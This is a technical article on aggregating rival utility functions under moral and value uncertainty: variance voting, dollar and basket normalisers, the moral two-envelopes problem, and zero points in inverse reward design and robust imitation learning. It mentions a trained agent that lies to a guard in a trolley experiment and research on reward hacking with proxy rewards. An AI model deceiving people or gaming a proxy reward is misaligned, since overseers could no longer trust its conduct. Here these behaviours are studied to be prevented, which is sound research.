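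Their second method, variance voting, takes the votes directly from the theories' values. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total value that theory i assigns to taking action a in situation s and then following the system's own policy. For each situation, the method computes the variance of Qᵢ over the available actions. It averages these variances over the situations that the agent meets under its policy, and calls the result σᵢ². The system then takes the action with the highest value of

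C₁·Q₁(s, a)/σ₁ + C₂·Q₂(s, a)/σ₂,

where C₁ and C₂ are the credences. Ecoffet and Lehman show that Nash voting leads to the same votes if each learner must vote in proportion to its theory's real values, votes have a quadratic cost and the sequence of situations is fixed.

Each theory's values must be calculated for the system's own policy, not the policy that is best under that theory. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the values for each theory's best policy instead, the agent often lied to the guard and then failed to push the man, which is worse under deontology than doing nothing and no better under utilitarianism. The utilitarian values supported the lie because they were calculated as if the push would follow, but the deontological values then blocked it.

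The two methods chose as follows:

| Problem | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley towards one person, or do nothing | Follows the theory with more credence, whatever X is | Diverts at lower utilitarian credence as X grows |
| Push the man, divert towards two people, or do nothing | Pushes or does nothing | Diverts when the credences are fairly close |
| As the first, with a "doomsday" action added | Unaffected | Often does nothing where it had diverted before |

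Ecoffet and Lehman could reduce both flaws of Nash voting by limiting what the learners knew. When each episode contained two trolley problems and the learners did not know the stakes of the second during the first, they saved some of their budget if few people were on the track. When the learners trained without knowing which theory they faced, the system sometimes found the compromise.

Variance voting responds to the stakes only because it averages over situations. With two options and a fixed X, dividing by the standard deviation would again make the decision depend only on the credences. A simplified calculation illustrates this by treating each episode as a single choice and X as uniform between 1 and 10. Diverting is worth −1 under both theories, and doing nothing is worth −X under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology. The normalisers are about 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology.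 The agent therefore diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism exceeds about 37% when ten people are on the track, or about 84% when there are two.

The doomsday action is worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. No agent would choose it under either theory, but in the same calculation it raises the normalisers to about 140 and 4.5. Utilitarianism loses much more of its weight than deontology, and the credence it needs when ten people are on the track rises from 37% to 78%. Min-max would do no better here, because its range also extends to −300. The problem of policy D thus recurs in a trained system that nobody had designed to favour inaction.

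One could delete doomsday before computing the variances, since both theories rank it last, but Ecoffet and Lehman argue that the designer would have to put it back if a third theory favoured it, even if that theory had only a tiny credence. They suggest computing the variance only over actions that the current policy takes, but they did not test this.

The experiments are better evidence about how the methods work than about how often the problems would arise. Each result comes from a single training run in a tiny environment with hand-written values. Nash voting was often unstable, and in those cases Ecoffet and Lehman showed the stage of training they judged most representative.

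Variance voting can also be unstable, because σᵢ depends on the policy and the policy depends on σᵢ. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case with two equally likely theories that disagree about a first move. When the agent makes the move one theory prefers, it reaches a situation where that theory has the higher variance, 1,300 compared with 1,252 for the other. That theory then gets less weight, so the agent switches to the other move. The same happens with the other theory, and the agent keeps switching. They expect an agent that can randomise to settle on making each move half the time. The mutual dependence between σᵢ and the policy makes variance voting a collective rule by Armstrong's definition, although normalising by variance across a fixed list of policies is an individual one.

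### Ranking theories and adjusting credences

More recent work on machine ethics has tried to do without a common scale, or to change the credences that go with it. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) ranks moral theories by priority. Any improvement under a higher-ranked theory outweighs every improvement under a lower-ranked one, so no exchange rate is needed. In the paper's running example, the best plan is to steal insulin under a utilitarian theory and to wait under an absolutist one. The higher-ranked theory determines the choice, but if the two have the same rank, the planner needs another way to decide. Different ranks also let the smallest concern of the higher theory override any concern of the lower one, however large.

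In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue that the credences should depend on the situation and even on the action. They describe a firefighting robot that can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin in a blockaded country. The value of the insulin depends on how long the blockade lasts, which the robot has no time to work out. They would therefore reduce the credence in utilitarianism when the robot evaluates saving the insulin, but not when it evaluates saving the patient.

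They prove that a broad class of rules, including maximising expected value, then violates the weak Pareto principle, so the robot may reject an action that every theory ranks higher. Suppose the insulin is worth 10 and the patient 8 under utilitarianism, and 2 and 1 under a second theory. Both theories start with a credence of one half. If the robot multiplies its utilitarian credence by 0.1 for the insulin alone, then rescales the two credences to sum to 1, they become about 0.09 and 0.91. The insulin scores about 2.7 and the patient 4.5, so the robot saves the patient.

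Szabo and Modgil regard this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and they don't think it is necessarily a fault. But once the weights differ between actions, a constant added to a utility function no longer cancels out. If we subtract 8 from both utilitarian values, which leaves the theory's preferences unchanged, the insulin scores 2 and the patient 0.5, so the robot saves the insulin. Variance normalisation can't prevent this, because it doesn't set each theory's zero point.

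## An everyday good as the common unit

Most of the rules so far let a hopeless policy such as D affect the exchange rate. The proposal by a commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* to give an extra dollar the same value under every candidate avoids this. The normaliser is then

N(u) = u(an extra dollar) − u(no extra dollar).

Dividing by this gap expresses utilities in dollars. If a dollar is worth 2 units under u, a small improvement of 6 units is worth $3. The system adds up these dollar values across the candidates, weighted by credence. The commenter's main reason was that most decisions concern small changes, so it isn't crazy to base the scale on the value of a small change.

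Any everyday good can replace the dollar. In the four-policy example, suppose an hour of the user's time is worth 0.5 under u and 1 under v. Then r is 0.5, which is below 2/3, so the system chooses A. Measured in hours, A is worth 20 under u and 2 under v, for a total of 22. B totals 21, C 18 and D 2. Deleting D, listing a policy twice or adding a catastrophic policy makes no difference, because none of these changes the value of an hour.

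Bargaining theory offers some support for a common unit. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* argues that if two parties each have enough of some resource to trade for any change of outcome, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions coincide. Both select the outcome with the largest total surplus, measured in that resource, and split the surplus equally. Suppose u and v are the utility functions of two people, each of whom values every hour equally, and D is the default. A has the largest surplus, 20 hours, all of which goes to the first person. She gives 10 hours to the second person, which lowers her utility by 5 and raises the second person's by 10, so they end up with 5 and 12. Both are better off than under C, the second person's favourite policy, which gives them 4 and 10.

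However, the payment has to take place. If u and v are rival hypotheses about a single user, there is no second person to compensate. If v turns out to be right, the user gets 2 and no compensation.

### What the value of a dollar leaves out

Armstrong replied that the value of an extra dollar depends only on a utility function's local shape, so two functions that are very close can get very different weights. Suppose one candidate function equals a person's wealth in dollars, and another equals that wealth rounded down to a multiple of ten. The two always differ by less than 10. But if she has $1,003, an extra dollar is worth 1 under the first and 0 under the second, so the second gets unlimited weight. If she has $1,009, the extra dollar is worth 10 under the second, which then gets a tenth of the weight of the first.

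The commenter answered that returns to money generally diminish, so a function's overall shape limits its local shape, especially if people can gamble. Fair bets solve the problem here. With $1,003, she can stake $3 on a 30% chance of ending up with $1,010. Her expected utility is then 1,003 under the second candidate too, and each further dollar adds 1 in the same way.

Bets don't help once extra money adds no utility under a candidate utility function. Suppose utility rises by 1 per dollar up to $1,000 under one candidate and up to $1,005 under another. At $1,003, an extra dollar is worth nothing under the first and 1 under the second, though the two never differ by more than 5. Min-max normalisation would give them almost the same weight.

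A candidate utility function that gives money almost no value is a more serious problem, because its normaliser is close to zero. Suppose that under a strict theory of honesty a lie has utility −10 and a dollar has utility 0.001. Avoiding the lie is then worth $10,000. If a dollar has utility 0.000001 instead, avoiding the lie is worth $10 million, even though the lie's utility is still −10.

The commenter had seen this risk and suggested replacing the dollar with a broad basket of resources, such as a small fraction of everything one owns. The commenter also found it less worrying than the corresponding fault in min-max, since a theory that places no value on extra resources will hopefully not require any. But a theory can require other things, as the theory of honesty would by forbidding the agent to lie, even though it would leave the agent's money alone.

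A basket also has to contain particular goods in particular amounts. Here are some invented values for the four-policy example:

| Unit | Value under u | Value under v | r | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An hour of time | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| A quiet room for the day | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | B |
| A hot lunch | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | C |
| One of each | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.63 | A |
| One of each and two more lunches | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.7 | B |

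Using a small fraction of everything a person owns as the unit settles the amounts, but two people with the same values and different possessions would then get different exchange rates. Min-max has a similar fault, because it gives different rates to people who differ only in what they can do.

### How a theory loses its whole budget

The commenter then found a worse fault in the method, which gives less weight to a theory that receives less money. Suppose an agent divides $100 between two moral theories, and each theory's utility is the natural logarithm of the dollars spent on it. If a theory receives x dollars, one more dollar adds about 1/x to its utility. Normalising divides the theory's utility by 1/x, so its weight is proportional to x.

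Let the credences be 0.6 and 0.4, and start from an even split. Both normalisers are 1/50, so they don't favour either theory, and the agent maximises

0.6·ln(x) + 0.4·ln(100 − x).

The maximum is at x = 60, so the agent moves to $60 and $40. A dollar is now worth 1/60 under the first theory and 1/40 under the second. The new weights are 0.6 × 60 = 36 and 0.4 × 40 = 16, which lead to a split of about $69 and $31. Each further round multiplies the ratio between the two budgets by 1.5:

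| Round | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| 1 | $60.00 | $40.00 |
| 2 | $69.23 | $30.77 |
| 3 | $77.14 | $22.86 |
| 5 | $88.36 | $11.64 |
| 10 | $98.30 | $1.70 |

In the limit, the second theory has no money and values a dollar infinitely. The commenter traced the mistake to a sign error. A theory that does better gains weight, but the proposal had relied on it losing weight. The same error had undermined the idea of measuring from the policy the system actually follows.

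The collapse doesn't depend on the logarithm. At any split, the rule makes a dollar worth one unit under each theory. The agent then weights these units by its credences, so it gains by moving a dollar from the less probable theory to the more probable one. After the move, the rule makes a dollar's value equal under both theories again, so the agent has the same reason to move another. If its credences are equal, it has no reason to move money in either direction and keeps its initial split.

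An agent could avoid this by computing the normalisers only once. If it started from an even split, it would stop at $60 and $40. But it would need a reason to start there, because starting from $80 and $20 leads to about $86 and $14.

The commenter concluded that the rule still seemed sane for value learning, though not for moral uncertainty. The comment doesn't explain why, but the calculation suggests a reason. Under moral uncertainty, the theories share a budget, and the size of a theory's share determines how much another dollar is worth under that theory. In value learning, the candidates all describe one person, who has the same amount of money whichever of them is right. Giving one candidate more weight doesn't make her poorer under another, so the weights don't feed back on themselves. This defence fails if the system spends her money on projects that have value under only some candidates,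 or if the candidates describe different people. In the second case, with logarithmic utility, someone who owns $1 million would get ten times the weight of someone who owns $100,000.

### Two elephants and a human

The choice of unit can reverse a decision even when there are only two candidates and two goods. Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, an essay by Brian Tomasik, describes an agent who can spare either one human or two elephants a temporary pain. On one view, every individual counts equally. On the other, individuals count in proportion to their neurons, and Tomasik assumes for simplicity that an elephant has a quarter as many as a human. (The figure is out of date, as he notes.)

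The agent gives each view a credence of one half. If it measures value in humans, the two elephants are worth ½ × 2 + ½ × ½ = 1.25 humans, so it should help the elephants. If it measures value in pairs of elephants, the human is worth ½ × ½ + ½ × 2 = 1.25 pairs, so it should help the human.

The name comes from an older puzzle about two envelopes, one of which contains twice as much money as the other. A player picks one and calls the amount inside it X. The other is equally likely to contain ½X or 2X, which averages 1.25X, so it seems that she should always switch. *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* (Shiller, 2024) explains the mistake with envelopes of $10 and $20. If she gains by switching, X is $10, and if she loses, X is $20. The gain and the loss are both $10, and switching only looks better because the unit, X, is a different size in each case.

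With other numbers, the two answers are no longer symmetrical. Suppose a single elephant counts for either a quarter of a human or two humans, at even odds:

| Unit | Elephant's expected worth | Human's expected worth |
|---|---|---|
| Human = 1 | ½ × ¼ + ½ × 2 = 1.125 | 1 |
| Elephant = 1 | 1 | ½ × 4 + ½ × ½ = 2.25 |

The elephant comes out slightly ahead in the first row, while the human comes out ahead by more than two to one in the second. The rows differ because the average of 1/X exceeds 1 divided by the average of X whenever X is positive and uncertain. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* (St. Jules, 2024) discusses an extreme case from Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in which a chicken counts for 1% of a human with probability one half, and otherwise for almost nothing. The chicken's expected value in human units is 0.005, which is small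 but may matter when there are many chickens, while the human's expected value in chicken units is astronomical.

Uncertainty about one person's preferences can cause the same problem. Tomasik quotes an example by the writer AlexMennen in which someone prefers C to B and B to A, but is unsure whether her preference for C over A is twice or ten times as strong as her preference for B over A. She can have B for certain, or a gamble with a 20% chance of C and an 80% chance of A. If A is set to 0 and B to 1, C is worth 2 or 10. The gamble is then worth 1.2 on average, which is more than B, so she should take it. If A is set to 0 and C to 1, B is worth 0.5 or 0.1, which averages 0.3. The gamble is worth only 0.2, so she should take B. The recommendation changes even though both calculations use the same information about her preferences.

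Tomasik thinks the problem can be solved when there is only one utility function and the uncertainty is about facts. Suppose happiness is the rate at which certain neurons fire. Scientists have measured it at 1 in a human, and think it equally likely to be ½ or 2 in a pair of elephants. The elephants' expected happiness is then 1.25, so an agent that wants the most happiness should create them rather than the human. Using the elephants' happiness as the unit for the human's would repeat the envelope player's mistake. This solution doesn't extend to two utility functions, because no measurement fixes a common unit for them.

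### Holding the human fixed

St. Jules and Shiller argue that many disputes about animals belong with the factual cases, and that we should therefore hold the value of human experience fixed. People know how bad a pricked finger feels, and learning that a human brain has 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion doesn't make it feel any less bad. Theories of consciousness are attempts to explain such experiences and identify which other creatures have anything like them. St. Jules compares this to the discovery that ice is water. We learn from it that there is more water in the world than we thought, but the value of the liquid water doesn't change.

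Shiller defends a project at the research organisation Rethink Priorities that estimated how much several farmed species matter. Under every theory, the project set the value of human welfare at 1 and the value of not existing as a subject of welfare at 0. But it assumed hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter, so most of its remaining uncertainty was about how brains and behaviour relate to feelings. Shiller's argument helps much less when the candidates disagree about what is valuable.

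In the comments on Shiller's post, a reader called titotal objected that an alien could reason in the same way. In titotal's example, a human and an alien each have a friend and must decide which friend to rescue, and moral worth depends only on the number of neurons. The human thinks it 50% likely that the alien friend has as many neurons as a human, 25% likely that it has a tenth as many and 25% likely that it has ten times as many. In human units, the alien friend's expected worth is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.025. The alien, using alien units, reaches the same figure for the human friend, so each wants to rescue the other's friend.

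Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, turned this into an argument about predictable losses. Someone who has forgotten what every experience is like should be indifferent between helping a human and helping an alien, so she would accept a penny to help the human. Once she has had some experiences, she uses them as her unit. Helping the alien now seems more valuable to her, so she pays two pennies to switch to the alien. She has lost a penny overall, and she could have predicted this at the start.

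Shiller replied that her probabilities could not have been symmetrical. If a human experience can be worth at most 2 units, and she learns that it is worth 2, then the alien's can be worth 4 only if the possible values for aliens extend higher than those for humans. In that case she had a reason to favour the alien from the start. St. Jules added that no human is in her position, since everyone has experiences before theorising about them. He could imagine an AI in that position, though, and suggested that it use a moral parliament or another method that needs no common unit.

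The objection about aliens matters most when several parties have to agree. A system that serves one user could use her experiences as its unit without having to convince anyone who started from different ones. But human experience doesn't provide a single unit. As St. Jules points out, a person may think an unpleasant feeling matters either twice or half as much as a frustrated preference. If she gives these ratios equal odds, the feeling is worth 1.25 frustrated preferences in expectation, and the frustrated preference is worth 1.25 unpleasant feelings. St. Jules proposes calculating separately from each plausible reference point. The agent can then take a weighted sum of the results if the ratios between reference points are known well enough, or use a moral parliament if they aren't.

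Shiller suggests matching theories wherever they value the same thing for the same reasons. Hedonism and a variant that also values personal autonomy have the same account of why pain is bad, so it is reasonable to treat a given pain as equally bad under both. We can then infer the value of autonomy from how much pain would be worth enduring for it under the second theory. For the hour of the user's time, this test is more useful than picking a familiar good. If u and v both value the hour because she needs rest, setting its value equal under both is defensible. If u values it for the money she could earn and v for the time with her children, the hour is no more a common unit than anything else. Shiller also notes that theories that value more things may have higher stakes under this method, since the variant of hedonism has all of hedonism's stakes plus those of autonomy.

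Tomasik would prefer a moral parliament, in which delegates for each view bargain over how to divide the available resources. He also tries the zero-one rule, setting the worst outcome (all three are hurt) to 0 and the best (none are hurt) to 1. Helping the elephants is then worth 2/3 on the view that counts individuals equally and 1/3 on the view that counts neurons. Helping the human is worth 1/3 and 2/3 respectively, so the agent is indifferent. Tomasik doesn't endorse the rule more generally, because it probably favours selfishness. An egoist can usually raise her own welfare by a tenth of its range much more easily than anyone can do the same for all the animals on Earth. *Multiplier arguments are often flawed* recommends the more modest step of writing out what each option is worth under every credible theory, instead of looking only at the theories that give one option a huge advantage.

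### Asking the person who makes the trade-off

A value-learning system can also get evidence from the person herself, because people compare unlike goods all the time. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) outlines Armstrong's research agenda, in which the AI does most of the work of inferring preferences, while people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the process for combining those preferences. That process could take its exchange rates from trade-offs the person already makes, such as whether an evening with friends is worth the lost sleep.

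Suppose that in the four-policy example u measures how well the user's career goes and v how well her family life goes. If she considers A and B equally good, then 10 + 2r = 8 + 5r, so r is 2/3. One such judgement fixes the rate, and further judgements test it. If she also considers B and C equally good, r would have to be 4/5, so either one of her judgements is mistaken or her values are not a weighted sum of u and v.

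This works because she cares about both u and v at the same time, which Tomasik calls value pluralism. If they are instead rival accounts of everything she cares about, u predicts she will say she prefers A to B, and v predicts the opposite, so her indifference is evidence against both. It may change the system's credences or lead it to look for a third candidate, but it can't set an exchange rate between u and v.

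Even with value pluralism, uncertainty about the rate brings back the two-envelopes problem. Suppose her answers leave r equally likely to be ¼ or 2. If the system averages r, it gets 1.125 and chooses C. If it averages 1/r, it gets 2.25, which corresponds to an r of about 0.44, and it chooses A. The geometric mean, √(¼ × 2) ≈ 0.71, gives the same rate whether the system averages r or 1/r and leads to B, but the designer would have to defend that average too. The system would do better to ask her to choose between A and C. They tie when r is ¾, so her answer would show which of the two rates is right.

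## Choosing the zero point in inverse reward design

A system that adds up its candidate utility functions needs only an exchange rate between them. If it plans for the worst case instead, it also needs a zero point for each candidate. This problem arose in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her reward function works on test maps of grass and dirt, but it gives no penalty for lava, which she never thought about. When the robot meets lava, it drives straight through.

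Their remedy, inverse reward design, has the robot treat the function Alice wrote, called the proxy, as evidence about the one she intended. They assume that Alice is more likely to write a particular proxy the better the resulting behaviour is, by her real standard, on the maps she had in mind:

P(proxy | w) ∝ exp(β · w·φ̃).

Here a reward function is a weighted sum of features, such as how many grass cells the robot crosses, and w is a candidate's list of weights. The term φ̃ is the robot's average feature values when it follows the proxy on the training map, and β measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule converts these probabilities into a credence for each candidate.

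The training map has no lava, so the weight on lava doesn't affect the value of φ̃ or of anything else the robot could have done there. The proxy is therefore no evidence about that weight, and seeing it doesn't change the robot's credences about lava.

The robot must then act on these credences. If it maximises expected reward, it behaves as if the average candidate were certainly right. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), which combines proxies written separately for different environments, plans in this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rejected it because it ignores the uncertainty that the robot has just worked out. If lava is as likely to be good as bad, its average weight may be close to zero, and the robot drives in again. They instead drew a sample of candidates and had the robot choose the path ξ with the highest worst-case reward:

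maximise over ξ the minimum over w of w·φ(ξ).

### How a constant decides the plan

The four-policy example shows how much the zero point matters in worst-case planning. Suppose the system scores each policy by the lower of its values under u and v, after subtracting the values of some reference policy:

| Reference policy | Worst value of A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 | B |
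| A | 0 | −2 | −6 | −10 | A |
| B | −3 | 0 | −4 | −8 | B |
| C | −8 | −5 | 0 | −8 | C |
| D | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | C |

Each of the three serious policies wins when it is the reference because each is efficient, meaning that no alternative is better under every candidate. Once we subtract the reference's own values, it scores 0 under every candidate, so its worst value is 0. If the reference is efficient, any alternative is no better than it under at least one candidate, so the alternative's worst value is 0 or less and it can at best tie.

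The units don't affect this argument, because multiplying a candidate by a positive number never turns a loss into a gain. They do matter when the reference is inefficient, like D. If we triple v and measure from D, the worst value of B rises from 3 to 8 while that of C stays at 4, so the system switches from C to B. It switches because u now gives the worst value for both policies, and B scores higher than C under u. In a weighted sum, tripling v would instead favour C, the best policy under v.

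Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same argument using a choice between two actions. If a designer encodes the features so that they are all zero for the second action, the robot takes that action unless the first is better under every candidate reward function. They call this clearly undesirable because the zero point of a feature encoding is usually arbitrary.

A badly placed zero can even defeat the purpose of the method. In the invented example below, the robot's journey always has the same number of steps, so adding 10 per step to a candidate reward function doesn't change how it ranks journeys.

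| Candidate | Reward per step on dirt | Reward per step on lava |
|---|---|---|
| Lava is pleasant | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Lava is deadly | 0.1 | −5 |
| Lava is deadly, plus 10 | 10.1 | 5 |

With the first two candidates, lava has a worst value of −5 and the robot avoids it. If we replace the second candidate with the third, the worst value is 0.1 for dirt and 0.5 for lava, so the cautious robot drives into the lava. Measuring each candidate's values relative to dirt corrects this, because lava's worst value is then −5.1 whether we use the second candidate or the third.

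Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that shifting every feature on the training map by a constant leaves the robot's credences unchanged. More evidence from the designer therefore wouldn't settle where the zero belongs, so someone has to choose a reference.

### Three reference points

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered three, each of which supplies a constant c to subtract from a candidate's reward before the robot takes the minimum:

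| Reference | Constant for candidate w | What the robot tends to do |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | c = w·φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state | Stay put when unsure |
| Average training features | c = w·φ̃ | Do what was familiar in training |
| Log normalising constant | c = log ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ, over all paths ξ | Do relatively well under every candidate |

With the initial state as the reference, staying there is worth 0 under every candidate reward function. The robot leaves only for an outcome that scores above 0 under every candidate in its sample. Staying put is a sensible default on a lawn but a poor one in the middle lane of a motorway, where stopping is dangerous.

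The second reference compares a path's features with those the robot would have encountered by following the proxy in training. If a path has the same mix of dirt and grass, the difference is zero and uncertainty about their weights cancels out. If the path crosses lava, uncertainty about lava's weight remains, because there was no lava in training. The default is therefore familiar behaviour, which may not be possible on the new map.

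The log normalising constant, c, comes from a model of an agent that usually takes high-reward paths. Subtracting c from a path's reward gives the log probability that such an agent would take that path. When differences in reward are large, the best paths dominate the integral, so c is close to the highest reward available and the score is roughly minus the regret.

In the four-policy example, the integral becomes a sum over the four policies, and the constant is about 10.13 for u and 10.01 for v. The worst score is about −8.0 for A, −5.0 for B and −6.1 for C, so the system chooses B. But the sum counts duplicate paths separately. If A appears 1,000 times, the constant for u rises to about 16.9, B's worst score falls to −8.9, and the system chooses A, whose worst score is −8.3. Such duplicates are hard to avoid, because a large grid may contain thousands of routes that differ only in the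 order of their turns. The result also depends on the unit of reward. If every reward is tiny, the constant becomes the average reward plus a number that is the same for every candidate, so the robot is in effect using the average reward of a random path as its zero point.

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) applies a related criterion, which measures regret directly, to planning with an uncertain reward function. A policy's regret under a candidate reward function is how far it falls short of the best policy for that candidate. The system picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In the four-policy example, the largest regrets are 8 for A, 5 for B, 6 for C and 10 for D, so it picks B. Adding a constant to a candidate doesn't change these regrets, so no further zero point is needed.

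The criterion still needs a unit. With min-max normalisation, the largest loss is 62.5% of the range for B and 60% for C, so the system picks C. If we delete D, C's largest loss becomes the whole range of u, and the system goes back to B. The hopeless policy D therefore also affects worst-case planning through the unit, even though using regret removes the problem of the zero.

### The Lavaland experiments

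Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their robot on grids they called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the fraction of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell and compared their method with a robot that treated the proxy reward as the true reward.

In the first version, the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain, including lava. In the second, it had two sensors whose readings matched throughout training. On the test map, lava registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other. Alice's proxy could have put its weight on either sensor and produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot had no reason to favour either one. The worst-case planner headed for the real target, where the two readings matched, and entered fewer lava cells than the literal robot did.

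The other two versions gave the robot no feature for lava. Each cell produced 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on its terrain, and the intended proxy gave a reward of 1 on the target, 0.1 on dirt and −0.2 on grass. In one version, the designer fitted a linear function to 1,000 examples of the three known terrains. In the other, she trained a classifier to recognise them and attached rewards to its output. With the linear function, the robot avoided lava about as well as in the simpler versions. The classifier made the task much harder for every method, because it had a fair chance of mistaking at least one lava cell for the target.

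Before these experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had compared ways of planning, using the first two versions. The biggest difference came from how the robot took the minimum. It could find the worst candidate for a path as a whole, or find the worst candidate separately at each step and add up the results.

Suppose a short cut crosses one cell each of two unfamiliar terrains, lava and mud. One candidate reward function gives lava −5 and mud 4, and another gives lava 4 and mud −5. A robot that takes the worst case over whole paths values the short cut at −1, since both candidates give it that total. A robot that takes the worst case at each step values it at −5 − 5 = −10, even though neither candidate gives both terrains −5. If a detour over dirt is worth −2, the first robot takes the short cut and the second takes the detour.

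The step-by-step method did substantially better, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute to sampling. To judge whole paths correctly, the robot needs a single sampled candidate under which every dangerous terrain is bad. When it judges step by step, it can use a different candidate for each terrain. Suppose there are three such terrains, and each has an independent 10% chance of being bad under any given candidate. In a sample of 50 candidates, the chance that all three are bad under the same candidate is about 5%, while the chance that all three are each bad under at least one candidate, not necessarily the same one, is about 98%. On this explanation, the step-by-step method partly makes up for a crude sample, and its extra caution might be harder to justify with a much larger one.

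Of the three references, average training features did best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attributed this to the similarity between the training and test maps. Despite the lava, the robot could usually find a path like those available in training. They expected the right reference to depend on the situation, and left the question to future work. The evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion, because on a map where every route crossed new terrain, the robot would have no such path and the results might differ.

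Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also stated a limit of the whole approach. A robot that avoids terrain because its value is uncertain also avoids good things it has never seen, such as a giant pot of gold. This caution does the least harm where the robot is unlikely to meet anything both new and valuable. They thought the robot would make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer further questions.

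### Measuring from a demonstration

Three years later, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, gave the zero point a larger part in the method. Their robot learns from a person's demonstration instead of a written reward function. They thought it excessive to avoid a new patch of red floor altogether because it might be lava, so they replaced the pure worst case with a mixture:

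λ × (average over all candidates) + (1 − λ) × (average over the worst 5%).

With λ = 1 the robot ignores risk, and with λ = 0 it considers only the worst 5%. They applied this formula to the reward a policy earns and to baseline regret, which is that reward minus what the demonstrator earned under the same candidate. Despite the name, a higher baseline regret is better.

In their gridworld, the cells were white or red and the cost of each colour was unknown. The demonstrator kept to white cells and covered only part of the grid. With λ = 0, the robot that measured reward alone took a short cut through a red cell, while the robot that measured from the demonstration avoided red entirely. Invented costs show why. Suppose the long route crosses eight white cells, as the demonstration does, and the short route crosses three white cells and one red one:

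| Candidate | Long route | Short route | Long minus demonstration | Short minus demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White costs 3, red costs 4 | −24 | −13 | 0 | 11 |
| White costs 1, red costs 10 | −8 | −13 | 0 | −5 |
| Worst case | −24 | −13 | 0 | −5 |

A robot that measures outcomes by reward alone keeps its journey short, because the main danger is that every step carries a large penalty. A robot that measures reward relative to the demonstration doesn't face this danger, because the demonstrator would have incurred the same penalty. Red is then the only remaining risk, so the robot takes the long route. This route comes out best for the same reason that A, B and C each did when used as the reference. When λ = 1, both robots maximise expected reward and the choice of zero point has no effect.

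*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to policies trained step by step and describes the effect of the baseline. If the robot and the demonstrator encounter a feature equally often, uncertainty about its weight adds nothing to the risk, while areas the demonstrator never visited count as riskier. Average training features had a similar effect in Lavaland, but here the reference is real behaviour rather than behaviour computed from a proxy. This baseline makes sense if the demonstrator avoided red on purpose, but if she simply had no need to go that way, the robot will wrongly treat her absence as a sign of danger.

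### Asking questions in the meantime

Other researchers took up the suggestion that the robot should ask questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the designer compare several possible reward functions by the behaviour they produce in a training environment. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, asked the same questions about whole batches of maps and had the robot plan cautiously until it had learned enough.

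With five maps in a batch, Liampas's system identified the true reward function after six questions. This took 30 answers, because each question needed a separate answer for every map. With ten maps, one question and ten answers were enough. When Liampas ran the earlier method on a single map, it came close to optimal behaviour after about 50 questions but never fully identified the function. The batch system needed about 40 answers when each new batch introduced features new to the robot. These conditions were favourable because the designer's answers were simulated by a program with access to the true function, whereas a person would have to judge the behaviours without it.

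Liampas compared two cautious rules. One takes the worst reward for each cell over a sample of candidates, and the other subtracts a multiple of the variance across candidates from the average reward. Subtracting the variance once gave the best balance between reward and certainty. This rule still depends on the zero point, because adding a constant to one candidate but not another changes the variance between them. Scoring the four policies by their average under u and v minus the variance leads to the same choice as the worst-case rule in every row of the first table.

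Liampas also found a version of the pot-of-gold problem and called it "blindness to success". The cautious robots often stayed near the start and ignored routes that were safe enough and had much higher rewards. Liampas warned that a robot with a high enough penalty on variance might even choose a harmful action because it was certain of that action's reward. As the answers came in and the uncertainty fell, the cautious robot's losses dropped sharply, at about the same time as an incautious robot became optimal.

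### A reference policy that fixes both zero and unit

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) considers every reward function that has a given correlation r with the proxy, rather than a sample of candidates. It measures the correlation over the situations that a reference policy visits, and gives all these functions the same mean and standard deviation under that policy. This combines variance normalisation with a zero point, but measures the spread over situations visited instead of over options. The particular mean and standard deviation don't affect the choice of policy, because every candidate shares them.

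Setting the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, they find that a policy's worst-case reward is

r·P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²).

P is the policy's average proxy reward, on a scale where the reference policy averages 0. χ² measures how much the mix of situations the policy visits differs from the reference policy's mix. The reference policy scores 0. If the true reward function is among the candidates, and the policy only enters situations that the reference policy also visits, its true improvement over the reference policy is at least its score.

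The earlier result about efficient references might suggest that the system would never leave the reference policy. It can leave because the candidates all correlate with the proxy, so some changes may be improvements under every one of them. A little algebra shows which. Let ρ = P/√χ², which is the correlation between the proxy and how much more often the new policy visits each situation. The score is positive when r and ρ are both positive and

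r² + ρ² > 1.

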